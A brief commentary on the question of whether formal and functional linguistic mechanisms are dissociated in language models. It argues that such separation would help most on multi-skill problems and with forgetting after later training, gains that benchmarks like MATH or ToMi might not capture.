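*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* raises the hypothesis that models would be better at reasoning and other uses of language if these were as separate from grammar as they are in the brain. Standard benchmarks may test this poorly because most of their questions call for one main skill. Separate neurons should help most with problems that combine several skills, such as working out both what a character believes and how much money she has. A more specialised model should also forget less about social situations when it is later trained on mathematics. A model could have both advantages and still score no higher on MATH or ToMi.
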